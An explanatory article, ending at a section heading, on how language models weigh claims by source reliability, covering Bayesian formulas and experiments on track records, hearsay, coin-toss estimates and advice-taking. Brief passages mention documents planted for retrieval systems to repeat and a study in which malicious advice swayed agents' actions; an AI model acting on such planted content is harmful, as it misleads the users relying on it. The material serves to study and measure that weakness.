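# How language models weigh evidence by its strength and source

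## What does it mean to weigh evidence by its strength and source?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it is given. Most models now also use material from outside their training, such as documents users paste in and pages a search tool returns. Some of this material is sound, some is mistaken, and a small part was created to get the model to repeat it. A model weighs evidence well if a new claim changes its answer by about as much as the claim warrants. Researchers who study whether models do this take their standards from probability theory and many of their experimental designs from the psychology of persuasion and advice.

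Suppose someone asks a model whether unemployment in a region rose last quarter. Based on its training alone, the model puts the chance at one in five. A search tool then returns a bulletin from the national statistics office containing the sentence "Unemployment in the region rose last quarter." In a second run of the same conversation, the tool instead returns an anonymous forum post containing the same sentence. The model should change its answer a lot in the first run and very little in the second.

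### How evidence reaches a model

A model can draw on information in its parameters and in its context. The parameters are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. They hold little or no information from after the training cutoff, the date when the training data largely end. The context is all the text the model receives with a request: instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents or search results. The model processes all this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chat formats mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, but they don't mark which sentences are reliable. The name of the statistics office is also just a few tokens in the sequence, so the model must have learned in training whatever effect the name has on its answer.

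Retrieval-augmented generation is the common way of filling the context automatically. The builder of such a system first splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a search component scores the passages by how well they match it and copies the best few into the prompt, and the model writes its answer using those passages. In the simplest version, the score measures only relevance, so a false passage about the subject can outrank a true one that mentions it briefly, and the model has to tell them apart. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, argue that every system of this kind ultimately depends on how the model updates its answer, and that better retrieval alone cannot fix a failure at that stage.

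Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases where the context contradicts what the model learned in training, or where two passages in the context contradict each other. The conflict alone doesn't show which side is right. A retrieved page may contradict the training data because the world has changed since the cutoff, or because the page's author made up a figure. A model that always follows the context will repeat the made-up figure, while one that always follows its training will give an outdated answer.

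### Bayes' rule with a source of known reliability

Probability theory has a standard answer to the question of how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to state in odds, where the odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the belief in a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the belief after seeing it. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

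Courts have learned, sometimes through mistakes, to keep the likelihood ratio separate from the prior. In *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, Cuellar (2025) analyzes a murder case in which police found a zipper pull in the defendant's yard that was consistent with the victim's jacket. A pull from the jacket would certainly match, while any other pull would match about one time in a hundred, based on Cuellar's guess at how many zippers were in circulation, so the likelihood ratio is about 101. But the pull could have been any of about 505 million others, so the prior odds were one to 505 million. Multiplying these by 101 gives posterior odds of about one to five million. A prosecutor who presents the 101 as the odds that the pull came from the jacket has left out the prior. It is easy to make a similar mistake when testing language models, because a final probability of 0.70 can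 reflect strong evidence or a model that started at 0.65.

A report from a source is also evidence, and its strength depends on how often the source gets such things right. Let r be the probability that a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly, and let r be the same whether the true answer is yes or no. If the claim is true, the source affirms it with probability r. If the claim is false, the source affirms it with probability 1 − r. The likelihood ratio is therefore r/(1 − r), and

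posterior odds = prior odds × r/(1 − r)

In the unemployment example the prior is 0.20, which makes the prior odds 0.25. If the statistics office has an r of 0.90, perhaps because it sometimes revises its early figures, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.10 = 9. The posterior odds are 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. The forum post, with an r of 0.55, barely changes the probability.

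| Source | r | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics office | 0.90 | 9.00 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Anonymous post | 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Source that is usually wrong | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The source in the last row is wrong nine times in ten, so it is as informative as the statistics office, but a claim should become less probable when this source affirms it. Few real sources are wrong that consistently, so in practice ignoring a bad source is usually close to the best policy.

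The assumption that r is the same either way matters more than it may seem to. A forum account that announces a rise in unemployment every quarter will be right most of the time in a bad decade, but its posts are worthless as evidence because it would have posted the same thing if unemployment had fallen. The share of a source's claims that turn out to be correct, which is what reliability ordinarily means, is therefore only a stand-in for what the formula needs. Usually the reader does not know r either and has to estimate it, sometimes from the claim itself, since a wild claim is a reason to doubt whoever made it. Philosophers have proposed several Bayesian models of source reliability. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compared the prominent ones and found that they differ subtly in their assumptions and resulting behaviour. For most real documents,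 then, nobody can name the one correct posterior. Experimenters get round this by either stating r in the prompt or testing only whether the better source moves the answer further, other things equal, and not by how much.

### What experiments vary

It is hard to hold other things equal. A bulletin from a statistics office tends to combine good methods, independence from the forums and unsurprising claims. If a model changes its answer after reading the bulletin, any of these could be the reason, and so could the official tone of the prose. Experiments therefore have to separate the effects of at least these four features.

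The likelihood ratio depends on the source's reliability, meaning its record of having been right, and on the quality and independence of the evidence. A survey of 20,000 households supports the unemployment claim better than a survey of twenty, whoever publishes it, and a second post that copies the first adds almost nothing. The plausibility of the claim belongs to the prior, and it limits how far even a good source can raise the probability. If the prior were 0.01 instead of 0.20, a report from the same statistics office would raise the probability only to about 0.08.

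Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, built 500 scenarios that vary source history, evidence quality and independence separately. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about a fact. To test source history, they swap the two observers' track records and keep everything else the same. To vary quality, they remove part of an identifying label from the photograph or log behind a report, so the record may not concern the right object. To vary independence, they change whether two speakers pass on separate observations or the same one.

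Psychologists were testing the effect of a source separately from its message long before language models existed. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course booklets of four articles on current issues, and attributed the same articles to different sources for different students. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine came either from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had. The researchers counted the students who moved towards an article's position and subtracted those who moved away. Across the four topics, this net change was 23.0% for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss described the doubting reader's attitude as "I know what he is saying,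 but I don't believe it", and the students did learn the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, with 84.0% of quiz items correct for the trusted sources and 81.5% for the distrusted ones.

Four weeks later the gap had vanished. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net changes of roughly 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss favoured the explanation that the students still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. The experiment had no neutral source, so it doesn't show whether trust increased an article's effect or distrust reduced it. It also doesn't show that the students discounted the distrusted sources by the right amount.

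In *Epistemic Vigilance*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) later proposed a general theory of this kind of caution. They argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, and that without them people could not rely so heavily on what others tell them. People judge whether a source is competent enough to know the truth and benevolent enough to share it. They also check the content against the background beliefs that come to mind as they interpret a message. When a message contradicts those beliefs, a listener who thinks little of the speaker can dismiss it, and one who holds the old belief only weakly can correct that belief. A listener who is confident in both the speaker and the old belief has to revise the belief or think less of the speaker. Vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, but vigilant people can still trust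 others most of the time. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where people step out without hesitation because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else.

The theory fits Bayes' rule fairly well. Vigilance towards the source bears on the likelihood ratio, and vigilance towards the content draws on the prior. The theory also separates understanding a message from accepting it, a distinction that applies to machines too. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of vigilance in language-model agents, had models rate the advice they received from −1 (wholly against the goal of the task) to 1 (the best possible step). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and benevolent advice 0.54, so the models could tell the two apart when asked, but malicious advice could still sway their actions. A test that only asks a model to grade its sources can therefore miss the influence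 that bad sources have on what it does.

### How researchers measure a model's belief

"Belief" here means the answer a model gives, or the probability it gives a claim. The experiments don't depend on models having beliefs in the human sense. Researchers measure belief in four main ways, and the choice of method can change the result.

The most direct way to measure how a model weighs evidence is to ask it to state a probability in words. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, did this after each of up to sixteen experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis. They measured the strength a model gave each result by the change in the logarithm of its stated odds. This change is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the model has in effect applied, so models with different priors can be compared. In decibans,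 their unit (ten times the base-10 logarithm), the statistics office's bulletin should be worth 9.5 and the anonymous post 0.9. Stated probabilities can be badly scaled, however. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four, but their forecasts scored no significantly better than a constant answer of 0.5.

A researcher with access to a model's internal output can read the token probability, the chance that the model assigns to "yes" or "no" as its next word, instead of asking the model for a figure. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found that this probability often disagrees with the figure the model states. They gave models information about a biased coin, either as a written record of tosses or as a statement of the coin's rate of heads from a source with a given accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B,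 a small open model, the next-token probability followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect tracking, but followed the source's statement with a slope of 0.01. When the researchers asked for a numerical estimate, the pattern reversed. In the three smallest models, the estimate followed the statement with slopes of at least 0.5 and the record with slopes between 0.02 and 0.32. A researcher using only one of these measures would have concluded that the model ignored evidence that clearly affected the other measure.

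Li and colleagues add that two equal estimates can differ in firmness. An observer who starts with no idea of the coin's bias should put the chance of another head at 0.5 after seeing either one head in two tosses or twenty in forty. One more head should raise that estimate to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second. To measure firmness in models, the researchers showed them new tosses and calculated how many observations their earlier belief had been worth. Across nine models, 64 observations counted as 20 to 53 when presented as a record, and as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary of the same counts. A model's resistance to a false claim may therefore depend on the form in which it received the true claim.

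Forced choice is a cruder measure because a single choice can hide a large shift in confidence. Zhang and colleagues make the model pick one of two candidate answers, then measure how much more often it picks a given answer after they swap the track records. A model whose confidence in an answer moves from 0.20 to 0.45 still makes the same choice. But the method doesn't require access to the model's internals or rely on its stated probabilities, and it measures what a user would see.

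Numerical questions allow a finer measure, the weight of advice, which also comes from psychology. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked people for the dates of historical events, showed them somebody else's estimate, and let them answer again. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

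One of Yaniv's sample questions asks when the Suez Canal opened. The respondent has answered 1905 and the adviser says 1830. If the respondent's final answer is 1885, the weight given to the advice is (1885 − 1905)/(1830 − 1905) = 20/75, or 0.27. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the respondent adopted it fully. The canal opened in 1869, so a respondent who moved about halfway to the advice would have been almost exactly right.

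The average weight in Yaniv's first study was also 0.27, which was too low. When two people are equally accurate and make their errors independently, each does best by moving halfway towards the other's estimate. More generally, if neither estimate is biased, the best weight for the other person's estimate is the variance of one's own errors divided by the sum of the two variances. That weight is 0.8 if the other person's errors are typically half the size of one's own, and 0.2 if they are twice the size.

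People give more weight to advice that seems better. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who sounded expert. These figures are a useful yardstick for models. However, Yaniv found that advice loses weight the further it lies from the initial answer, so an experiment whose obscure sources give figures further from the model's initial answer will make the model look more discerning about sources than it is.

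### Two errors

A model can err by accepting bad evidence, such as a figure from a false document that someone planted for the system to find, or by rejecting good evidence, such as an accurate news report that contradicts its out-of-date answer. Bailey and colleagues point to the same two dangers in people, who lose the benefit of accurate advice if it sounds poor and give inaccurate advice too much weight if it sounds expert.

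A test for only one of these errors cannot establish good judgment, because a model can pass it without any. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score when every claim it is shown is false, and a model that agrees with everything gets one when every claim is a true correction. Attempts to improve a model also have to be checked for both errors. Suppose a warning in the prompt cuts the acceptance of false claims from 60% to 30%. If the acceptance of true claims also falls, from 90% to 60%, the warning has only made the model less likely to accept any claim. If it stays at 90%, the warning has produced selective discounting, which means relying less on bad evidence while relying as much as before on good evidence.

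Ashkinaze and colleagues, who score models against three standards of good updating, ran an experiment that could reveal both errors. In nearly 670,000 trials with thirteen models, they asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model what figure a named news source had given, and asked again. That figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The model began with the right answer in 36.5% of trials and gave it up in 8.2% of all trials. When it began with a wrong answer, it moved towards the truth in 21.3% of all trials, moved away from it in 22.1%, and did not move in 20.1%. A test made up only of false claims would have caught most of the harmful changes but missed many of the helpful ones.

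The trials in which a model kept a wrong answer are harder to judge, and Ashkinaze and colleagues class them as neutral. Keeping the answer was an error if the source's figure was correct, but sensible if that figure was even further off. Four of the five multipliers produced a false figure, so keeping the answer may have been sensible in many of these trials.

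## Do models move further when the stated reliability is higher?

When a prompt states how reliable each source is, the model doesn't have to infer it from a name or a tone of voice, and nearly every large model can identify the more reliable source. The effect on the model's choices ranges from no change to a complete reversal, and some of this variation comes from how the researchers asked.

### Exchanging two track records

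One scenario in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues concerns a reference binder in a storage room. A trusted record gives the binder's location at 10:00. The model then reads conflicting later reports from two observers, one placing the binder in the upper cabinet and the other in the lower. Part of the binder's identifier is missing from the evidence behind both reports, so neither is conclusive. The prompt also gives the results of eight earlier checks on each observer, in which the first was right seven times and the second four. The model must choose the location the evidence better supports for 14:00.

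In a second version, the two observers swap track records. A model's score is the change, in percentage points, in how often it picks the second observer's location. A model that always follows the better record scores 100, and one that makes the same choices in both versions scores 0. The researchers also ask the model which observer had the better record, in a separate request so that it doesn't see its answer to one question when it answers the other.

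The table gives results for seven of the thirteen models on the 300 most tightly matched scenarios. The last column comes from a different set of conditions, explained below.

| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Change in choice after the exchange (points) | Effect of complete identification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
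| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 8.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 12.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.8 |

All seven models identify the better record almost without error, so the first column doesn't predict the second. Occasional misreadings can't explain the low scores. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the better observer both times, its score rose only from 33.0 to 33.1. Newer models aren't reliably more responsive. OpenAI's score rose from 6.3 with GPT-5.4 to 100 with GPT-6 Sol, but the three 27-billion-parameter models in Alibaba's Qwen series scored 0.7, 4.0 and 0.0 in order of release.

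The recognition scores make some models look better than they are, because they cover only cases where one observer was more reliable. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-5.4 recognized the tie in 4.3% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.7 in 31.7%. Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol, both among the most responsive models, recognized it in 100% and 99%. Qwen3.8-27B almost never recognized the tie, and it could state both observers' exact counts only 36.2% of the time. Some models may therefore be able to tell which record looks better but be poor at judging how good either one is.

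A score of 0 is a mistake if the two locations start out equally likely. If we take the track records at face value, an observer who is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, and one who is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1. Eight cases are few, so a reader who began with no idea of the observers' accuracy would estimate it at 0.8 and 0.5, which lowers the first ratio to 4. With either estimate, an ideal reader would side with the more accurate observer and score 100.

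But the locations may not be equally likely at the start, because the trusted record from 10:00 supports one of them. Suppose a model thinks the odds are nine to one that nobody has moved the binder. A report from the better observer that it has moved, with a likelihood ratio of 7, cuts those odds to nine to seven. The model is now much less confident, but it still answers that the binder is where it was, and it gives the same answer with the records exchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't specify a correct answer for these scenarios and measure only the change.

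This defence doesn't work for every model that ignored the track records. Swapping the records moved Qwen3.5-27B by 0.7 points, but reversing the order of two reports in the text moved it by 43.7 points, in favour of the report it read last. The order would not have mattered so much if the model's answer about where the binder was had already been settled. The defence is harder to rule out for Qwen3.8-27B, where the order of the text made a difference of only 8.2 points. Restating the records just before the question raised the score in some of the Qwen models, so these patterns are not fixed.

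The researchers separately tested the quality of the current evidence by removing part of the object's identifier in some scenarios, which should pull the record's likelihood ratio towards 1. No model moved by more than 15.1 points. GPT-6 Sol moved by 4.8 points, compared with 94.3 points in response to track records in the same set of conditions. A small effect could be right, because nobody told the models how often a partly labelled record concerns the wrong object. Even so, the results mean that a model's responsiveness to one credibility cue is a poor guide to its responsiveness to another.

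The differences between models largely disappear when the evidence settles the answer. When the evidence also included a trusted record of the location at 14:00, all seven models in the table chose correctly at least 96.8% of the time.

### Sources that are right 95% or 55% of the time

One condition in Li and colleagues' coin experiments tests whether a model discounts a weaker source by a sensible amount, which forced choices can't show. The prompt describes a source whose earlier forecasts were accurate either 95% or 55% of the time, then gives the source's claim about the probability of heads on the next toss. The model then estimates that probability itself, usually as a number of heads in a hundred tosses.

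Their ideal observer treats the source as right with probability r, the stated accuracy, and as uninformative otherwise. If s is the probability of heads that the source claims, the observer's estimate is

estimate = r × s + (1 − r) × 0.5

When the source claims 0.75, the estimate should be about 0.74 if the source has been accurate 95% of the time and 0.64 if it has been accurate 55% of the time. This calculation discounts an unreliable source less than the yes-or-no formula does, because it assumes that an inaccurate claim carries no information about the answer. In the yes-or-no formula, a wrong claim means the opposite answer is true, so a source that is right 55% of the time is barely better than a coin flip. The prompt doesn't make clear which assumption applies, and a model could reasonably discount the weaker source by more than this calculation does.

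The models discounted it less. The slopes in the next table show how far the estimate moves for each one-point change in the claimed rate. The last two columns give the share of that slope that remains after the model sees 16 more tosses.

| | Slope, 95% source | Slope, 55% source | Share kept, 95% source | Share kept, 55% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer before new tosses | 0.95 | 0.55 | | |
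| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.88 | 0.74 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

Gemma-3-27B copied the weaker source's figure as closely as the stronger source's. Both Qwen models adjusted for accuracy, but by at most about half as much as the formula recommends.

The later tosses test whether a model treats new evidence about the coin as evidence about the source too, which the first estimate can't show. Suppose a source has claimed 0.75 and only four of the next sixteen tosses land heads. The ideal observer disregards the source's claim, whatever accuracy the prompt stated, and estimates about 0.28. If twelve of the sixteen land heads instead, the observer raises the probability that the 55% source was right from 0.55 to 0.82.

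Of the six models tested this way (8 to 32 billion parameters), Qwen3-32B was the only one in which stated accuracy affected both the first estimate and how much of the claim remained after the tosses. Its estimates still moved away from the claims too slowly. The formula would keep well under half of either source's claim, given the same rates and tosses. Llama-3.1-8B neither discounted the weaker source nor moved away from either source's claim. Gemma-3-12B discounted the weaker source at first but then kept that source's claim.

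Qwen3-8B initially accepted both sources' claims, but after sixteen tosses it had kept 0.77 of the reliable source's claim and only 0.30 of the unreliable one's. The stated accuracy affected how much of the claim the model kept, but not its initial answer. When the researchers asked for the probability of heads on the next toss instead of the expected number in a hundred, the model discounted the less reliable source immediately, with a slope of 0.60 compared with 1.11 for the reliable source.

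### Equal answers that respond differently to new evidence

A model can reasonably revise two equal estimates by different amounts if one is based on more evidence. Li and colleagues found that models also do this when both estimates are based on the same evidence. They gave each model either a full record of 64 coin tosses or a one-line summary of the counts, and kept the cases where the resulting estimates were within 0.02 of each other. They then added the same 16 tosses to both. An ideal observer would revise both estimates by the same amount, because the summary contains everything in the record that is relevant to the estimate.

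Only Qwen3-32B moved further when the stated reliability was higher. In four of the other five models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate based on the record. In the fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary-based one. Because the models err in opposite directions, no single correction would work for all of them.

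Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep no running count of the evidence behind an answer, and instead produce each new answer by rereading the text in their context. How firmly a model holds its earlier answer would then depend on what it recovers from that text. A summary that gives "64 observations" makes the proportion of heads easy to find, but the model has to take a further step with the number 64 before its answer becomes firmer. Their results with written reasoning fit this account. When three Qwen models first wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, 64 observations counted as between 58 and 67 in either form.

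A model's agreement with a source's figure is therefore weak evidence that it trusts the source. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise a source's claimed rate at all when asked for the expected number of heads, but when asked about the next toss, it revised the rate as if the claim had the weight of 54 observations. In Qwen3-32B, the same change of question reduced a claim's weight from 77 observations to 5.5. If a model fully adopts a correction that a user pastes in, the user still can't tell from that whether the model will keep it after the next document.

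### Sources described only in words

Outside laboratories, users rarely state a source's accuracy as a percentage and are more likely to write that somebody mentioned something. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how this wording affects a model's probabilities. Each test item starts with a photo caption and a statement that may or may not be true of the scene, followed by a sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. In everyday reasoning, for example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, until one learns that a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby. Jhang introduced the further sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and asked for the probability of the statement.

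Each model gave its prior and its posteriors in separate requests. The main measure is the average movement in the expected direction over a pair of sentences, one that strengthens the statement and one that weakens it. The prior cancels out of this average, leaving half the distance between the two posteriors:

movement = (probability after the strengthening sentence − probability after the weakening sentence) / 2

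Jhang ran the test on 15 configurations, each a combination of a model and a way of running it. With the "you learned" wording, each configuration's average movement was between 16.1 and 28.9 percentage points, so all of them could use the new sentences. The hearsay wording reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15. Of the other two, gpt-oss-120b had a reduction of 0.9 points, which could have been chance, and the small Qwen3.5-4B had a statistically negligible increase of 0.6 points.

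The discount for hearsay was a moderate share of the total effect. GPT-6.1-Sol moved 25.3 points for information it had "learned" and 5.4 points less for hearsay, a reduction of about a fifth. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 the reduction was about a seventh. In some models, the discount differed between strengthening and weakening sentences. In OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, hearsay cut the effect of strengthening sentences from 14.4 points to 4.7 but left the effect of weakening sentences unchanged. In GPT-6.1-Sol, most of the reduction came from weakening sentences, whose effect fell from 24.7 points to 16.5.

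Hearsay ("someone said") also raised the share of updates that went against the expected direction in all seven configurations for which Jhang reports the comparison. The share rose from 16.3% to 22.1% in OLMo-2-7B and from 7.9% to 12.5% in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of some updates rather than just shrinking them all in proportion.

Random variation could account for part of this. When Jhang repeated identical prompts, the stated probability differed between runs by an average of 7.7 points in OLMo-2-7B and 9.6 in Qwen3-8B. If hearsay shrinks the typical update, this variation will push more updates below zero, even if the model never treats hearsay as evidence for the opposite. The variation in GPT-6.1-Sol was only 2.3 points, so this explanation is weaker for that model, although its wrong-way share also rose less, from 9.2% to 11.7%.

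The format of the question sometimes affected movement more than the source did. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the average movement fell by 7.9 points in Qwen3-8B and 13.7 in OLMo-2-7B, several times the drop from hearsay in each model. The change of format affected the stronger models less. In GPT-6.1-Sol, it reduced movement by only 2.5 points, less than half the drop from hearsay.

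These results don't show whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount. Annotators recorded only whether each sentence made the statement more or less likely, so there is no correct probability to compare with. The prompt also doesn't indicate how often "someone" is right. A discount of a seventh may be too large if people seldom err about what is happening in front of them, and it is far too small if the speaker is guessing. Many answers also had little room to move. Both before and after the new sentences, between a quarter and two-fifths of the single-estimate answers in the three original configurations were at or below 5% or at or above 95%.

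### When the weaker source is also right

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, used a sharper contrast than "someone said" by generating pairs of supporting texts for science questions, with one text attributed to a source such as a professor's peer-reviewed paper and the other to a source such as an anonymous blog post. Other pairs contrasted detailed with vague evidence, recent with old findings, and controlled experiments with casual observation. The models tested were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both now several generations old.

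The models stated higher confidence after the stronger texts and answered more consistently over repeated samples, which is a second measure of confidence. Across the four kinds of contrast combined, differences this large would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.015 for stated confidence and 0.038 for sampling). The probability that the models assigned to the words of their answers showed no such increase.

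Both texts in every pair supported the correct answer, so the test can't show whether a model would have trusted the blog when it was wrong. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. With the more reputable source, they became more confident but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with more detailed evidence, and suspect that the extra detail made the answer harder to pick out.

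Their test of "coincidental" evidence, in which the supporting text reaches the correct answer by guesswork or vague memory, comes closer to separating what a source concludes from whether there is good reason to believe it. Without any evidence, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 67% of the science questions correctly, with an average stated confidence of 0.85. Sound evidence raised these figures to 84% and 0.94. Coincidental evidence raised accuracy about as much, to 85%, but stated confidence was 0.84, slightly below its level without evidence. GPT-4o showed the same pattern.

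Kim and colleagues interpret this as a failure to register that the evidence was unreliable, since the models used it to answer and their confidence did not fall significantly. The result could also be read more favorably, because the models' confidence rose after a sound explanation but not after a lucky guess, roughly as a careful reader's would. The other two measures support Kim and colleagues' interpretation, because the models' word probabilities and the consistency of their samples rose about as much for guesses as for sound evidence.

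The result was clearer on school mathematics problems, where the coincidental text contained faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right number. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 8% to 84%, with an average confidence of 0.99, so it was evidently taking the final number without much regard for the steps. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 24% to 54%, and its confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Rejecting bad reasoning made GPT-4o miss correct answers here because the reasoning always ended in the right number, but the same caution would have helped in a test where it ended in a wrong one.

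A passage about a different science question has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it shouldn't change a model's answer or confidence. But such passages cut GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 67% to 53% and its confidence from 0.85 to 0.71. Passages from another field did less harm. An experimenter who compares a weak source with no source may therefore mistake the distracting effect of extra text for distrust of the source.

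### Do models update too little or too much?

Many of these tests have no correct answer, so some researchers compare a model with itself. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took every term of Bayes' rule from the model's own token probabilities. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, who may be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers.

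The researchers first read off how probable the model finds each name before the remark, and then how probable it finds each name after it. In separate runs they put a name first and read off how probable the model finds the remark. This gives them two quantities:

expected update = log [P(remark | Austen) / P(remark | Shakespeare)]

observed update = log [P(Austen | remark) / P(Shakespeare | remark)] − log [P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare)]

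Bayes' rule requires the two to be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 combinations of a category (such as a name), a remark and a conversation history. It was positive in every model, from 0.48 in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 in a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more consistent by this measure, and across five model families the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

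Consistency in this sense doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved a third as far as its own likelihoods implied would have a perfect coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the observed update on the expected one, which should be 1. The slope was below 1 in every model, and between 0.30 and 0.48 in those they tabulate. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a slope of 0.457, which means that evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by about three.

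Measurement error can also produce a slope below 1, so this result is weaker evidence that models under-update than it looks. The probability that a model assigns to a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, which adds random error to the expected update. That error lowers the slope even when the model updates correctly. Imran and colleagues found a lower slope where the model assigned the evidence a lower probability, and they suspect that unlikely sentences in their data contributed to the low slope. They tested only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, and none was much larger than 14 billion parameters.

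In the coin experiments, models sometimes made the opposite error. After 64 tosses, an ideal observer's prediction should have a slope of 0.20 on the proportion of heads in sixteen new tosses. When Li and colleagues put the new tosses on a separate line, the slope was 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B's next-token predictions and 0.76 for Qwen3.8-27B's. Relative to the new tosses, Llama-3.1-8B weighted the first 64 as if they were only 17 observations, and Qwen3.8-27B as if they were 21. When the researchers added the same sixteen tosses to the end of the existing line instead, the slopes fell to 0.00 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.18 for Qwen3.8-27B.

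A line break can thus make a model over-react where it would otherwise under-react. We can't say in general whether language models update too little, at least when they answer without written reasoning. A slope measured on sentences about favourite authors shouldn't be assumed to hold for news reports or search results.

### Why the results differ

In the track-record experiment, a model responds to reliability if it changes sides when the better record moves to the other side. In the coin experiment, it responds to reliability if its estimate is closer to the better source's claim, or if it keeps to that claim for longer. With hearsay and anonymous blogs, a model only has to move less or be less confident than it is with the alternatives. A model can pass some of these tests and fail others without being inconsistent.

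Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice in the binder scenarios and similar ones, but it did give slightly less weight to the less accurate source in the coin experiment. When a source's claimed rate of heads rose from 50% to 75%, the model's estimate rose by about 22 points for the more accurate source and about 18.5 for the less accurate one. A shift of three or four points in confidence will seldom change a choice between two cabinets.

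OpenAI's recent models seem to differ in the other direction, since GPT-6 Sol changed sides every time while GPT-6.1-Sol discounted hearsay by only about a fifth. Although these are different models, a single good reasoner could produce both results. Even a slight advantage in reliability should decide between two sources whose answers are equally plausible, but the wording may justify only a modest drop in confidence when there is one source of unknown reliability.

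A score of 100 points also doesn't show whether a model weighs reliability or only ranks sources by it. A model that always believes the observer with the better record would score 100 in the exchange, whether the records were seven against four or five against four, and it would keep believing that observer despite strong contrary evidence. To distinguish weighing from ranking, an experiment would need at least several levels of stated reliability, and the model would have to answer with a probability. The experiments described here compare only two levels at a time. They can show that a model moves further for a better source, as many do, but not how its trust grows as reliability rises from 55% to 95%.

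## Do models trust reputable sources more than obscure ones?

Few documents come with a record of how often their author has been right, so readers usually have to guess how reliable a source is from its name, whether that is a ministry, a newspaper or a stranger's account. Language models in the same position fairly consistently favour institutions and experts over private individuals. Among real news sites, though, they revise their answers almost as much for an unreliable site as for a reliable one.

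### Invented facts from invented sources

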